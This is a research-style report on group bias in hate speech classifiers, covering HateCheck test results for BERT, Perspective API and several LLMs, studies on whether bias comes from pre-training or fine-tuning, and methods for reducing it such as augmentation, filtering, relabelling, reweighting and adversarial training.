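HateCheck has 29 tests, each for one thing a classifier should be able to do. Eighteen contain hateful cases, such as threats, slurs or hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless cases that resemble hate. "I love immigrants", for example, differs by one word from the hateful case "I hate immigrants".

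Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. The interviewees' most frequent concern was that moderation systems flag *counter-speech*, posts that quote or mention hate to oppose it. The researchers left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

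Most cases come from templates such as "I live with two ___", each filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. If a classifier treats the seven sentences differently, the group's name must be the reason.

Five annotators labelled each of the 3,901 original cases. Fewer than four agreed with the intended label on 22 cases. Röttger and colleagues removed these and all other cases from the same templates, 173 in total, so that no group would have fewer sentences than another. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

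### BERT and Perspective API

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT-base model on the Davidson data and another on the Founta data. They merged all labels except "hateful" into one non-hateful class and gave the rare hateful tweets extra weight in training. In December 2020, they also tested Perspective API's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share of test cases each model classified correctly.

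| Test | Correct label | Cases | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate ___" | hateful | 140 | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Positive mention ("I love ___") | harmless | 189 | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Negated hate ("No ___ deserves to die") | harmless | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
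| Counter-speech that refers to hate | harmless | 141 | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
| Hateful slur | hateful | 144 | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | harmless | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| Harmless swearing | harmless | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| All hateful cases | hateful | 2,563 | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% |
| All harmless cases | harmless | 1,165 | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% |

The two BERT models had overall accuracies of 63.2% and 60.2%, and Perspective API had 76.6%. A program that labeled every test case hateful would score 68.8%, higher than either BERT model.

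The model trained on the Davidson data flagged 78% of the positive mentions, nearly as high a share as for sentences like "I hate ___" (89%). The model trained on the Founta data did better but still flagged nearly half of the positive mentions. Perspective API handled neutral mentions fairly well but positive ones poorly.

All three classifiers failed on negated hate. Perspective API, the most accurate overall, wrongly flagged 96% of sentences like "No ___ deserves to die". The classifiers also flagged between 67% and 84% of counter-speech, which supports the interviewees' concern. But they handled harmless swearing well, so they do not flag every strong word.

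Accuracy on reclaimed slurs depended heavily on the word. The model trained on the Davidson data was right about 17 of the 19 cases with the N-word spelled with a final "a" and all 15 with "b*tch", but wrong about all 47 with "queer" or one of two anti-gay slurs. The model trained on the Founta data got all 19 N-word cases wrong and 11 of the 15 "queer" cases right. Each model seems to have learned from its training data which slurs to classify as hate, largely regardless of how people use them.

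### Missed hate by group

A classifier can also fail a group by missing hate against it. Röttger and colleagues compared the seven groups on 421 templates that have a version for each group.

| Group named | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% |
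| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% |

These figures combine missed hate with false flags, but it is possible to work out a minimum for missed hate. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless, according to Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. The model trained on the Davidson data classified 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, or 147. Even if all 147 were hateful, it missed

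(325 − 147) / 325 = 55%

of the hate against women. By the same calculation, the model trained on the Founta data missed at least 52% of the hate against disabled people.

The Davidson model behaved roughly as if it flagged every sentence that named one of the groups, except women. Such a rule would correctly classify six sevenths (86%) of the "I hate ___" cases and one seventh (14%) of the "I love ___" cases. The model scored 89% and 22%.

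The labels probably explain the exception for women. The Davidson annotators usually labelled sexist slurs as offensive, and Röttger and colleagues merged that label into the harmless class, so the model may have learned that abuse of women is not hate speech.

### Scores across target identities

In 2024, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran a similar comparison on five detectors:

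- HateBERT, fine-tuned on OffensEval
- ToxDect-roberta, a RoBERTa-large model trained on the Founta data and designed to rely less on dialect, swear words and identity terms
- Perspective API's identity attack score
- two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's LLM for content moderation

They used 333 HateCheck templates, each in seven versions, one per group. They subtracted the median score of a template's seven versions from each version's score, then averaged the differences for each group. For instance, if a sentence about women scores 0.50 and the median is 0.62, the difference is −0.12.

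All five detectors gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta's scores shifted most, despite its purpose, and its scores for sentences about Black people were on average 0.34 above the median. The larger Llama Guard model was less biased than the smaller one.

To see how this affects detection, Jin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) to write more varied sentences for most of the same tests. The table shows the share of hateful sentences each detector caught.

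| Target | HateBERT | ToxDect-roberta | Perspective API | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 59% | 25% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Disabled people | 61% | 23% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| Immigrants | 76% | 36% | 58% | 81% | 79% |
| Trans people | 78% | 35% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| Gay people | 87% | 81% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Black people | 86% | 96% | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Muslims | 85% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

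Perspective API was about 80% accurate for every group on HateCheck, but on sentences written by GPT-3.5 it caught nearly all the hate against Black people and only 55% of the hate against disabled people. Part of the gap may arise because these sentences differed from group to group. Hate against women often took the form of stereotypes, for example that women are terrible drivers, and the detectors generally struggled with milder stereotypes. But results on the HateCheck templates, where only the group's name changes, point in the same direction.

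The same study found that detectors often mistake negative emotion for hate. HateBERT flagged 68% of harmless sentences whose main emotion, as identified by GPT-4o, was negative, compared with 9% of those whose main emotion was positive. The figures were 17% and 5% for Perspective API, and 6% and 2% for the larger Llama Guard model. HateBERT's result looks worse than it is because OffensEval counts insults against individuals as offensive, while GPT-HateCheck counts them as harmless. Still, people who respond to hate with anger or sadness are more likely to have their posts flagged.

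### Four LLMs on the same templates

Wang and Song tested four LLMs from Chinese developers in September 2026. They asked each model whether each HateCheck case was hateful, without defining hate speech, and requested a short reason. The models' *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966. On the same measure, the two BERT models would score 0.56 and 0.57, and the 2020 version of Perspective API would score 0.69.

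To compare groups, Wang and Song calculated each group's *excess error* on the 421 shared templates. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the LLM misclassifies template *t* when it names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. Then

excess error of *g* = average over templates of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the six other groups *h*]

Here is the calculation for women with four invented hateful templates:

| Template | Women | Other groups missed | Difference |
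|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | 0 of 6 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | missed | 6 of 6 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | caught | 3 of 6 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| 4 | caught | 0 of 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The average is 0.125, an excess of 12.5 percentage points. Template 2 adds nothing because the LLM missed every version of it, so the sentence itself must be hard to classify. Wang and Song calculated the measure separately for hateful templates, where an error means missed hate, and for harmless ones, where it means a false flag. The results for missed hate, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

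| LLM | Balanced accuracy | Excess for women, in points | Excess for immigrants, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap for women, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and no clear gap. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model treats groups equally.

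Wang and Song describe this as the same failure that Röttger and colleagues found in BERT. Both models err in the same direction, but Hy4 missed roughly a tenth of the hateful cases about women (32 cases), whereas BERT trained on the Davidson data missed more than half.

The LLMs' stated reasons suggest how the gap arises. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Hy4 missed the version about women but caught at least one other version in 30 templates, and its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of them. For DeepSeek, the
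figure was 9 of 16. An LLM's explanation may not match what determined its answer, but a moderator reading these explanations would still see different standards applied to different groups.

In some templates, the difference may be defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A threat against "that woman" is therefore weaker evidence of hatred for a group. This reasoning does not justify the LLM's other errors, such as labeling "Women are just so sickening" as harmless.

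Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not reliably help, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's responses cited that omission as the reason for no longer flagging some attacks on immigrants.

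Definitions also account for most of the 26 errors that all four LLMs shared. In 24 of these cases, the LLMs classified abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech, while HateCheck labels it non-hateful.

### Comparing false flags fairly

The LLMs also seemed to flag harmless posts about some groups much more often than others, but less so once Wang and Song held the wording constant. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, the harmless cases differ between groups in number and content. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) reports 178 about gay people, 125 about Black people and 106 about immigrants, and only some groups have cases with reclaimed slurs. Such slurs appeared in eight of the 13 cases about Black people that GLM wrongly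 flagged. On the shared templates, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

Most of the apparent bias against mentions of a group therefore came from errors on reclaimed slurs. Those errors still harm people who use the slurs, but they need a different remedy. The comparison is also rather imprecise because it uses only 96 harmless templates, so a single error shifts a group's rate by about one point.

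*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services on four existing datasets of real posts and found more false flags on posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Posts about women were moderated most accurately overall, the opposite of what HateCheck would suggest. Because the posts about each group were worded differently, neither result shows how the services would treat sentences that differ only in the group named. Like HateCheck, the study found that hate against disabled people often goes undetected.

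This problem does not affect the results from HateCheck's shared templates, so the gap in BERT's treatment of women still holds. The gap in false flags between Muslims and women that Balkır and colleagues found probably holds too, because their sentences, about 45 per group, match the number of neutral and positive mentions of each group in HateCheck. Differences in wording explain most of the false-flag gaps in the four LLMs, but not the much larger ones in BERT.

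### How far the results apply

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, not that it works well overall. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a RoBERTa model trained on existing datasets and three rounds of posts written by annotators, many of them intended to fool earlier versions. The model classified 95% of HateCheck correctly, compared with 60% for the first version, yet annotators who tried to fool it still succeeded with 27.7% of their new posts. The high score may also partly reflect the training data, since the annotators had received hints about weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests.

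The cases have been public since 2021, so developers can also train on them. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on half of the cases. Its accuracy on the rest rose sharply, but its macro F1 on the Davidson and Founta data fell. In HateCheck, extra spaces between letters appear only in hateful cases, and the model apparently learned to treat them as a sign of hate. It gave a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship a 99% probability of being hateful because the writer had put spaces between the letters.

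The LLMs tested in 2026 may also have had HateCheck in their pre-training data, which would inflate their balanced accuracy. Memorisation is less likely to explain the gap between groups, because all seven versions of a template have the same label in the public file.

The sentences are also short and artificial, with an average of nine words. Röttger, who is not a native English speaker, wrote most of them, and seven of the ten annotators were white. The annotators' near-perfect agreement would be hard to reproduce on real posts with reclaimed slurs, because even members of the same community often disagree about them. Sentences written by an LLM are more varied but have other errors. One GPT-HateCheck case for reclaimed slurs, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur. Another calls for the eradication of heterosexuals and is labelled "harmless", although sexual orientation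 is a protected characteristic.

HateCheck covers only English, but similar tests in other languages have found some of the same weaknesses. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. OpenAI's o3 did best in all four, with F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Without fine-tuning, the LLMs generally did worst on counter-speech and also struggled with negated hate.

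The groups that classifiers protect least vary by language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) tested a multilingual relative of RoBERTa in ten languages, after fine-tuning it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data. On the French templates, its macro F1 was highest for women (70.9) and lowest for gay people (56.4). Its score for women was also the highest in Mandarin and the second highest in Italian. The Spanish training data came from HatEval, which contains many examples of hate against women.

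## Whether bias comes from pre-training or from fine-tuning data

BERT and RoBERTa may learn hostile associations with a group during pre-training, from web pages, news and books, or during fine-tuning, from labelled posts in which the group's name appears mostly in abuse. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the idea that stereotypes learned in pre-training carry over into a fine-tuned classifier's errors.

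If the bias comes from pre-training, weakening the stereotypes in RoBERTa before fine-tuning should reduce false positives, and developers should look for a pre-trained model with few stereotypes. If it comes from the labelled posts used for fine-tuning, any encoder trained on those posts should make much the same errors, and developers should focus on improving that data.

### Altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning

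Steed and colleagues used two tasks. One was detecting toxicity in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had studied, with 50 identity terms. The other was predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography with the pronouns removed.

To measure stereotypes before fine-tuning, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about, for example, a gay friend or a Muslim sibling. Another classifier then rated how negative the 20 likeliest words were. After fine-tuning, they measured the bias against each term as a ratio:

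bias of term = false positive rate for comments with the term / false positive rate for all comments

For biographies, they compared how often the classifier recognised the right occupation for people who use "she" and people who use "he".

They altered RoBERTa in three ways: adding random noise to its word vectors, skipping pre-training altogether, and applying SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which vectors differ by gender and subtracts them. SentDebias weakened the stereotypes about occupations, but the fine-tuned classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often if their biographies had used "he". The published SentDebias results cover only biographies, so the evidence on toxicity comes from the other two changes:

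| RoBERTa before fine-tuning | Accuracy on toxicity | Correlation of term biases with those of unaltered RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.3% | |
| Uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| No pre-training | 67.4% | 0.64 |

Even without pre-training, the classifier was biased against many of the same terms, so the labelled comments alone can produce much of this bias. The typical bias was slightly smaller without pre-training, but the bias against "gay" was not.

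The lower correlations are hard to interpret because those classifiers also performed poorly. A program that flagged nothing would be roughly 90% accurate on these comments. Some of the change in bias may reflect a classifier that had learned little.

### What predicts the false positives

Steed and colleagues then used a regression to compare the two explanations. For toxicity, it had roughly this form:

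log(bias of term) = β₀ + β₁ × negative associations before fine-tuning + β₂ × share of the term's mentions that are toxic + controls

The controls included how common each term was. Across all the pre-trained versions, raising the negative associations by 0.1 (one standard deviation) went with a 3.7% higher false positive rate (β₁ = 0.376), and raising the toxic share by 10 percentage points went with a 6.3% higher rate (β₂ = 0.626). For biographies, the fine-tuning data mattered far more than the stereotypes. Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the differences between groups.

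The evidence is stronger for biographies than for toxicity. In unaltered RoBERTa, the two toxicity coefficients were almost equal, at 0.591 and 0.650. Adding the toxic share to the regression raised the explained variation from 7% to 29%, so the comments clearly matter. But it barely changed the coefficient for negative associations, from 0.569 to 0.568. That coefficient should have shrunk if the associations predicted false positives only because the comments contained the same prejudices. With a different measure of the associations, it did shrink, from 0.399 to 0.292, and was no longer statistically significant. Pre-training may therefore contribute separately to the false positives, though its contribution is smaller or less certain.

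### Removing the identity terms

The labelled comments used for fine-tuning do not seem to explain all of the bias. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that contained any of 50 terms, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. In a model without pre-training, the biases that remained had almost no correlation with the original ones (0.09), but in pre-trained RoBERTa the correlation was still 0.93. Deleting only the toxic comments with these terms changed the biases even less (0.99). Balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation also had little effect.

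Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa falls back on how people use the terms on the web. If its pre-training text often used "gay" as an insult, the word's vector may resemble those of other insults. Fine-tuning the classifier to score insults as toxic then raises the score for "gay" too, even if no labelled comment contains it. In this account, the bias requires both pre-training and fine-tuning.

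Adding examples may work better than deleting them. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on 40% of a set of 400,000 online comments from Jigsaw. In one version, they applied SentDebias before fine-tuning. In another, they left the encoder unchanged but added copies of comments with the named group swapped, so that, for instance, the same sentence appeared with Muslims, Jews and Christians. The table shows the gap in recall between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims or Jews, in percentage points.

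| Encoder | No correction | SentDebias before fine-tuning | Swapped comments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 10.9 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| BERT | 6.3 | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa | 16.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |

Balancing the data nearly closed the gap, while SentDebias had mixed effects. Gaps in the false positive rate, at most 2.2 points to begin with, followed a similar pattern. But the test favored the balanced data because Elsafoury and colleagues had built the test set by swapping groups in the same way, so the improvement might be smaller on ordinary posts. Swapping groups also cannot teach a classifier that naming any group is harmless in itself.

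### When a correction carries over

SentDebias alters an encoder before it learns to detect hate speech. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues instead corrected RoBERTa for bias while fine-tuning it on one dataset (*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2020). They then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the encoder on a second dataset with no further correction.

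The correction for identity terms penalized the classifier for relying on group words, while the correction for African American English (AAE) used training that made the dialect hard to detect from the encoder's vectors. The table shows how often the final classifiers flagged tweets in AAE or New York Times text containing group words. The researchers treated all of these texts as harmless.

| First dataset → final dataset | Texts | Final dataset only | Both, no correction | Both, corrected on the first | Final dataset only, corrected |
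|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront → Gab | news | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gab → Stormfront | news | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% | 16.3% |
| Founta → Davidson | AAE tweets | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 22.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions trained on both datasets. The correction lowered the share flagged by 8.6, 4.2 and 2.3 points. The largest drop is the least certain, since the results for Gab varied by 5 to 11 points between runs. The AAE test included no White-aligned tweets, so it cannot show whether the gap between the dialects shrank. Correcting the model directly on the final dataset worked better for news but not for AAE.

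Jin and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the correction lasts. After the first round, group words had little influence on the classifier's score, and small changes to the encoder's parameters barely affected that influence. The bias was therefore slow to return in the second round. But the correction did not always last. When they corrected for identity terms and AAE together, using Stormfront and Founta, the final Gab classifier flagged at least as many news texts as an uncorrected one.

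These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues because the two teams changed different things. SentDebias removes general associations from the vectors, but fine-tuning on biased posts can build new ones. Jin and colleagues changed how RoBERTa uses group words when it classifies a text as hateful or not, which is nearly the same task it performs on the second dataset. Their correction also came from labelled posts, so it supports the view that fine-tuning matters most. For developers, an encoder already corrected on a similar task may be a better starting point than one whose stereotypes have been removed in general.

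### Choosing a pre-trained model

Published stereotype scores may not help developers choose an encoder that will be fair after fine-tuning. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared two stereotype measures for 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with differences in the false positive rate between groups after fine-tuning on Jigsaw or HateXplain data. Of the 12 correlations for gender, race and religion, seven were negative and only one was above 0.3.

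The bias measures may partly explain this. One compares how close a group's name is to pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic words, all six of the measure's correlations rose, to between 0.04 and 0.49. Elsafoury and colleagues also criticise the sentence templates that Steed and colleagues used to measure stereotypes. Using measures they chose themselves, Elsafoury and colleagues found a consistent positive link between one stereotype score and unfairness, but a negative link for another.

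Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, designed a measure closer to hate speech. It pairs sentences that describe a member of a group with either an insult or a compliment, and counts how often the model rates the insulting version as more likely. BERT did so in 68% of pairs about disabled people, 58% of pairs using words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and 71% of pairs using "heterosexual" and "cisgender". BERT may therefore associate insults with any mention of sexual orientation, though the 71% figure is based on only two words. Higher scores tended to go with larger gaps in false positives after fine-tuning, but the study compared only three encoders and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

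The choice of encoder does make a difference, even if these scores do not predict it well. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 models on the Jigsaw and HateXplain data, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to DeBERTa-large with 400 million. They compared posts that mention religion, race or gender with posts that do not, so they tested whether naming any group matters. Their measure is the larger of two gaps:

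unfairness = max(|difference in recall|, |difference in false positive rate|)

If recall is 80% for posts about religion and 76% for others, and the false positive rates are 15% and 5%, the unfairness is 0.10.

Models with similar accuracy differed in unfairness by up to 0.10 on the Jigsaw data and 0.15 on HateXplain. Model size explained little of this difference. Larger models were only slightly fairer (the correlations between size and unfairness were −0.36 and −0.19), and the small DistilBERT had the best combination of accuracy and fairness for religion on HateXplain.

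The random seed used in fine-tuning mattered much more. It set the output layer's starting values and the order of the posts. When Baldini and colleagues changed only the seed, the unfairness of several models on HateXplain changed by 0.15 or more, as much as it differed between models. DeBERTa-large's unfairness ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

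Baldini and colleagues found that fairness on Jigsaw kept improving with more labelled data after accuracy had levelled off. On the much smaller HateXplain dataset, fairness went up and down with no clear trend. They caution that their models differ in design, size and pre-training text all at once, so the study cannot show which of these causes the differences in fairness between models.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, isolated the effect of pre-training text. They further pre-trained copies of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then fine-tuned them all on the same hate speech data. The copy trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hate against Black people and 85.1 on hate against white people. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. Pre-training text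 can therefore affect how well a classifier detects hate against different groups, but these differences were under two points. They might be larger with hateful text, which Feng and colleagues had filtered out.

The encoder and the labelled data can also interact. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined Bengali sentiment classifiers. When fine-tuned on the same dataset, a multilingual BERT favoured Indian identities, while a Bengali BERT favoured Bangladeshi ones. A developer therefore has to test the finished classifier, preferably over several training runs, because neither the encoder nor the dataset can be judged fair on its own.

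### Prompted LLMs

A prompted LLM is not fine-tuned on labelled posts, a step that could overwrite what it learned earlier. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that bias carries over when models are prompted. They tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models on deciding which of two workers a pronoun refers to. The models' gender stereotypes about occupations were nearly the same with and without a task prompt, with correlations of at least 0.94. In question answering, the lowest correlations were 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

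Sivakumar and colleagues did not test hate speech detection. They also used the same measure before and after prompting, which makes a high correlation more likely than in the studies of fine-tuned encoders. Still, removing stereotypes from the model itself may be more useful for LLMs than it was for RoBERTa. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), LLMs with reduced gender stereotypes made fairer decisions in many of the settings tested, although lower stereotype scores did not consistently mean fairer results.

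## Methods for reducing the biases

The labelled posts used for fine-tuning seem to cause much of the bias, so developers can try changing those posts or their labels. They can also keep the data and change how much each post counts in training, add a second training goal, or adjust the finished classifier's decisions. Most of these methods reduce the biases somewhat, but few come close to removing them. Several make the rates for two groups more equal partly by flagging more posts from both.

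### Adding harmless posts

In the earlier example, a training set has 10,000 posts, a tenth of them hateful, and "gay" appears in 60 hateful and 40 harmless posts. Adding 500 harmless posts with the word lowers the hateful share of posts containing it from 60% to 10% (60 of 600). This is about the same as the share in the whole dataset, so "gay" is no longer evidence of hate.

Dixon and colleagues removed less than a third of the gap between identity terms this way. Elsafoury and colleagues nearly closed the gap between religions by adding copies of comments with the group swapped, but they measured this on test comments built the same way. Both methods need a list of groups and don't help groups missing from it.

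### Filtering and relabelling

Other methods remove training posts instead of adding them. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods on RoBERTa-large. They used about 86,000 tweets from the Founta data and merged the abusive and hateful classes into one "toxic" class.

Filtering is based on the idea that a very simple classifier that labels a tweet correctly may be relying on a shortcut, such as a swear word. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and discards the tweets that most of them label correctly. DataMaps records a full model's confidence in each tweet's correct label during training. Tweets are "easy" if that confidence is consistently high and "hard" if it is consistently low. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the tweets each time and compared the results with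 those from a random third.

They also tried correcting the labels. They gave the language model GPT-3 four examples of AAE translated into White-aligned English and had it translate the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic. If a classifier then judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. For example, GPT-3 turned "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you", and the label changed. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

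| Training data | F1 | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 92.3 | 16.8% | 10.2% |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| AFLite third | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.3% |
| Hard third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| Easy third | 91.9 | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| All tweets, relabelled | 91.6 | 12.7% | |

Relabelling the training tweets lowered false positives on African American English (AAE) the most, by about a quarter. It also lowered F1 by 0.7 points, but the test tweets kept their original labels, so some of that drop may come from correct predictions being scored against wrong labels. Training on the hard tweets lowered both false positive rates without reducing F1, while AFLite did no better than deleting tweets at random.

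Filtering the training data can weaken the link between a word and a label without making the classifier fairer, and it can make the classifier fairer even when the link gets stronger. In the easy third of the training data, identity terms were more closely tied to the toxic label than in the full data, yet the classifier trained on that third had the lowest false positive rate for those terms.

The relabelling also has weaknesses. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and a translation that drops an insult makes an abusive tweet look harmless. The classifiers used on the translations were also trained on the disputed labels. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice.

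### Reweighting the posts

Mozafari and colleagues kept every tweet and label but gave some tweets more weight. Their method, adapted from work on fact-checking, targets pairs of neighbouring words that occur mostly in one class. In the Waseem data, for example, pairs containing "islam" or "muslims" were typical of the racism class.

Each tweet *i* gets an extra weight α_i. For a word pair *j* and a class *c*, the method calculates

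b(j, c) = [sum of (1 + α_i) over tweets with pair *j* and label *c*] / [sum of (1 + α_i) over all tweets with pair *j*]

This is the weighted share of the pair's tweets that belong to the class. The program then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ_j max_c b(j, c) + λ‖α‖

The first part is small when no class dominates any word pair. The second part keeps the weights from growing too large. During fine-tuning, BERT's loss for each tweet is multiplied by the tweet's weight:

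loss = −(1 + α_i) × ln(probability of the correct class)

Suppose "talking bout" appears in four training tweets, three labelled offensive and one labelled neither. With no extra weights, the pair's share for "offensive" is 3/4. If the harmless tweet gets α = 2, it counts as three tweets, and the share falls to 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. Now compare that tweet with one of the offensive ones, which has α = 0. If BERT gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 for both, the losses are

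offensive tweet: −1 × ln(0.5) = 0.69

harmless tweet: −3 × ln(0.5) = 2.08

Training therefore gives three times as much weight to classifying the harmless tweet correctly, which makes BERT less likely to associate "talking bout" with abuse.

The table shows the average probability that plain BERT gave to each class for 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 White-aligned ones.

| Training data | Class | Before: AAE, White-aligned | Ratio | After: AAE, White-aligned | Ratio |
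|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | racism | 4.9%, 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8%, 0.7% | 3.7 |
| | sexism | 16.2%, 5.5% | 2.9 | about 24%, 9.2% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | hate | 5.8%, 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3%, 3.1% | 1.4 |
| | offensive | 36%, 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3%, 10.6% | 1.8 |

The best result is for "offensive", where the average for AAE tweets fell by almost half. For sexism, the lower ratio is misleading because it fell only when the average for White-aligned tweets rose proportionally more than the average for AAE tweets. The AAE average still rose from 16% to about 24%, and the gap between the dialects widened from about 11 percentage points to 14.

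Reweighting lowered BERT's F1 from 81 to 78 on the Waseem data and from 91 to 86 on the Davidson data. Mozafari and colleagues explain that word pairs go with the same labels in the test set as in the training set, so a classifier that relies on them less loses points. These F1 scores may again be weighted averages, which show little about performance on the small hate class. The researchers tried four designs and reported only the one that reduced bias most, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

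### Training against a dialect detector

Unlike reweighting, *adversarial training* uses information about dialect during training. It is meant to make the encoder's vectors useless for telling dialects apart. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied it to a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network, not to BERT.

Their system has a classifier that predicts the abuse label from the encoder's vector and a second network, the *adversary*, that guesses from the same vector whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, two steps alternate. First, the adversary trains to guess the dialect as well as it can. Then the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier train to minimise

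α × loss(abuse label) + (1 − α) × loss(adversary's guess, 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% probability of being in AAE. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so this term had 19 times the weight of the first. They tested the system on AAE tweets from the labelled datasets and on about 20,000 AAE tweets from Blodgett's collection, which they assumed were all harmless.

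| Trained on | AAE tweets from | Label | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| | | hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| | Blodgett | abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| | | hateful | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Davidson | offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
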